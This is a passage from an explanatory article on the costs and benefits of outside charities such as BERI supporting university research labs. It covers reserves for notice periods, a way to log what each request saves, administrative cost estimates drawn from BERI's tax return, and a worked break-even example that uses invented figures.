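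The notice period should be at least as long as the slowest item takes. Four months of a full-time engineer's wages at $75 an hour come to about $52,000, before payroll taxes. The charity should set this aside from the group's grant at the start, because a charity like BERI has little unrestricted money. Holding this reserve shortens the engineer's job, which is a real drawback on a one-year grant. A group with a small grant may prefer to accept the risk and tell the engineer about it.

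The plan should also cover a researcher leaving the group, which caused one of the complaints in BERI's survey. In principle, an outside charity can keep employing an assistant when a professor moves to another university, but it may have approved the group rather than the professor. The professor should ask which it approved and request a few months of continued support while the charity considers the new position.

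### Keeping a record

A group can measure the value of its own support better than a general survey can. The lab manager needs to log one line per request, recording when it was made and completed, the researcher hours saved, the full cost, and what the group would probably have done without the support.

The manager should write down the likely alternative when the request comes in, before anyone knows how well the charity handled it. A note such as "Ask the department, about three weeks" is enough. Researchers should count only their own working time as hours saved. A three-week delay may take up only two hours of a researcher's time if they can do other work while they wait. If the delay would have meant missing a conference deadline, the manager should note that separately, because any value put on it would be a guess.

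The full cost includes the charity's staff time, even if the laboratory gets it free. BERI could easily supply a figure for this time, since Cooper wrote that its staff "obsessively track" it. An hour of direct help costs more than an hour's salary because staff also spend time on finance, management and other work that keeps the charity running. A deputy paid $130,000, the middle of BERI's 2026 range, costs about $140,000 with payroll taxes. If the deputy spends 35 percent of a 2,080-hour year on direct support, those 728 hours cost about $190 each.

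BERI's 2024 tax return can be used to roughly estimate its administrative cost per group. Its two executive directors that year cost $289,963 in pay and benefits, and accounting, legal fees and insurance cost another $84,918. Spread over 37 university groups, this is about $10,000 per group, which is probably too high for the typical group because MATS also used some of these services. The return classifies only $413,157, or 5.5 percent of BERI's spending, as management costs. That figure may leave out some administrative costs, because much of the staff time spent on hiring and payments can count as program spending.

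Projects that would not have happened without the charity need a different measure, because they use researchers' time rather than save it. Suppose the charity pays a contractor $6,000 to build a tool and spends $1,500 of staff time arranging this. The funder can ask the professor whether they would rather have the tool or $7,500 for anything else in the laboratory. If the professor would take the money, the project was probably not worth funding, even though it depended entirely on the charity.

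### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory makes 30 requests to a charity in a year: 20 small purchases, and 10 larger jobs such as arranging a short contract or a workshop. Without the charity, the laboratory would have completed all 30 through the university. Wages and purchase prices would be the same either way, so the comparison omits them. All the figures are invented, including the $75 an hour for a researcher's time, except the $190 an hour for the charity's staff.

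| | 20 small purchases | 10 larger jobs | All 30 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher hours saved | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Value of those hours | $1,500 | $9,750 | $11,250 |
| Charity's staff time | $3,800 | $7,600 | $11,400 |
| Charity's bank fees and insurance | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| University staff time avoided | $1,200 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| Extra cost of using the charity | $3,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
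| Net gain | −$1,500 | $3,750 | $2,250 |

If *C* is the charity's full cost, *A* is the cost of the alternative and *v* is the value of a researcher's hour, the support pays for itself when the hours saved exceed

*H* = (*C* − *A*) / *v*.

The laboratory breaks even if the support saves it ($12,000 − $3,000) / $75 = 120 hours a year, or four hours per request. It saved 150 hours, so the support was worth having, but not by much. The gain disappears if the researchers overestimated their savings by a quarter, or if an hour of their time is worth only $60. The lower figure could be realistic if doctoral students would have done most of the paperwork.

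The laboratory could do better by sending its small purchases to the university, because the charity spends an hour on each and saves a researcher only an hour. The net gain would then rise from $2,250 to $3,750, provided the charity's staff used the 20 freed hours to help someone else, as they probably would at a charity as busy as BERI.

The professor has little reason to make this change, because the charity's help is free and still saves an hour on each purchase. The charity could show the professor what each request costs, or agree to handle only certain kinds. Its help with the larger jobs now saves 13 hours each and would break even at eight. If the university hired a good administrator who cut the researchers' own work on each of these jobs by five hours, the charity's help with them would have no net benefit either.
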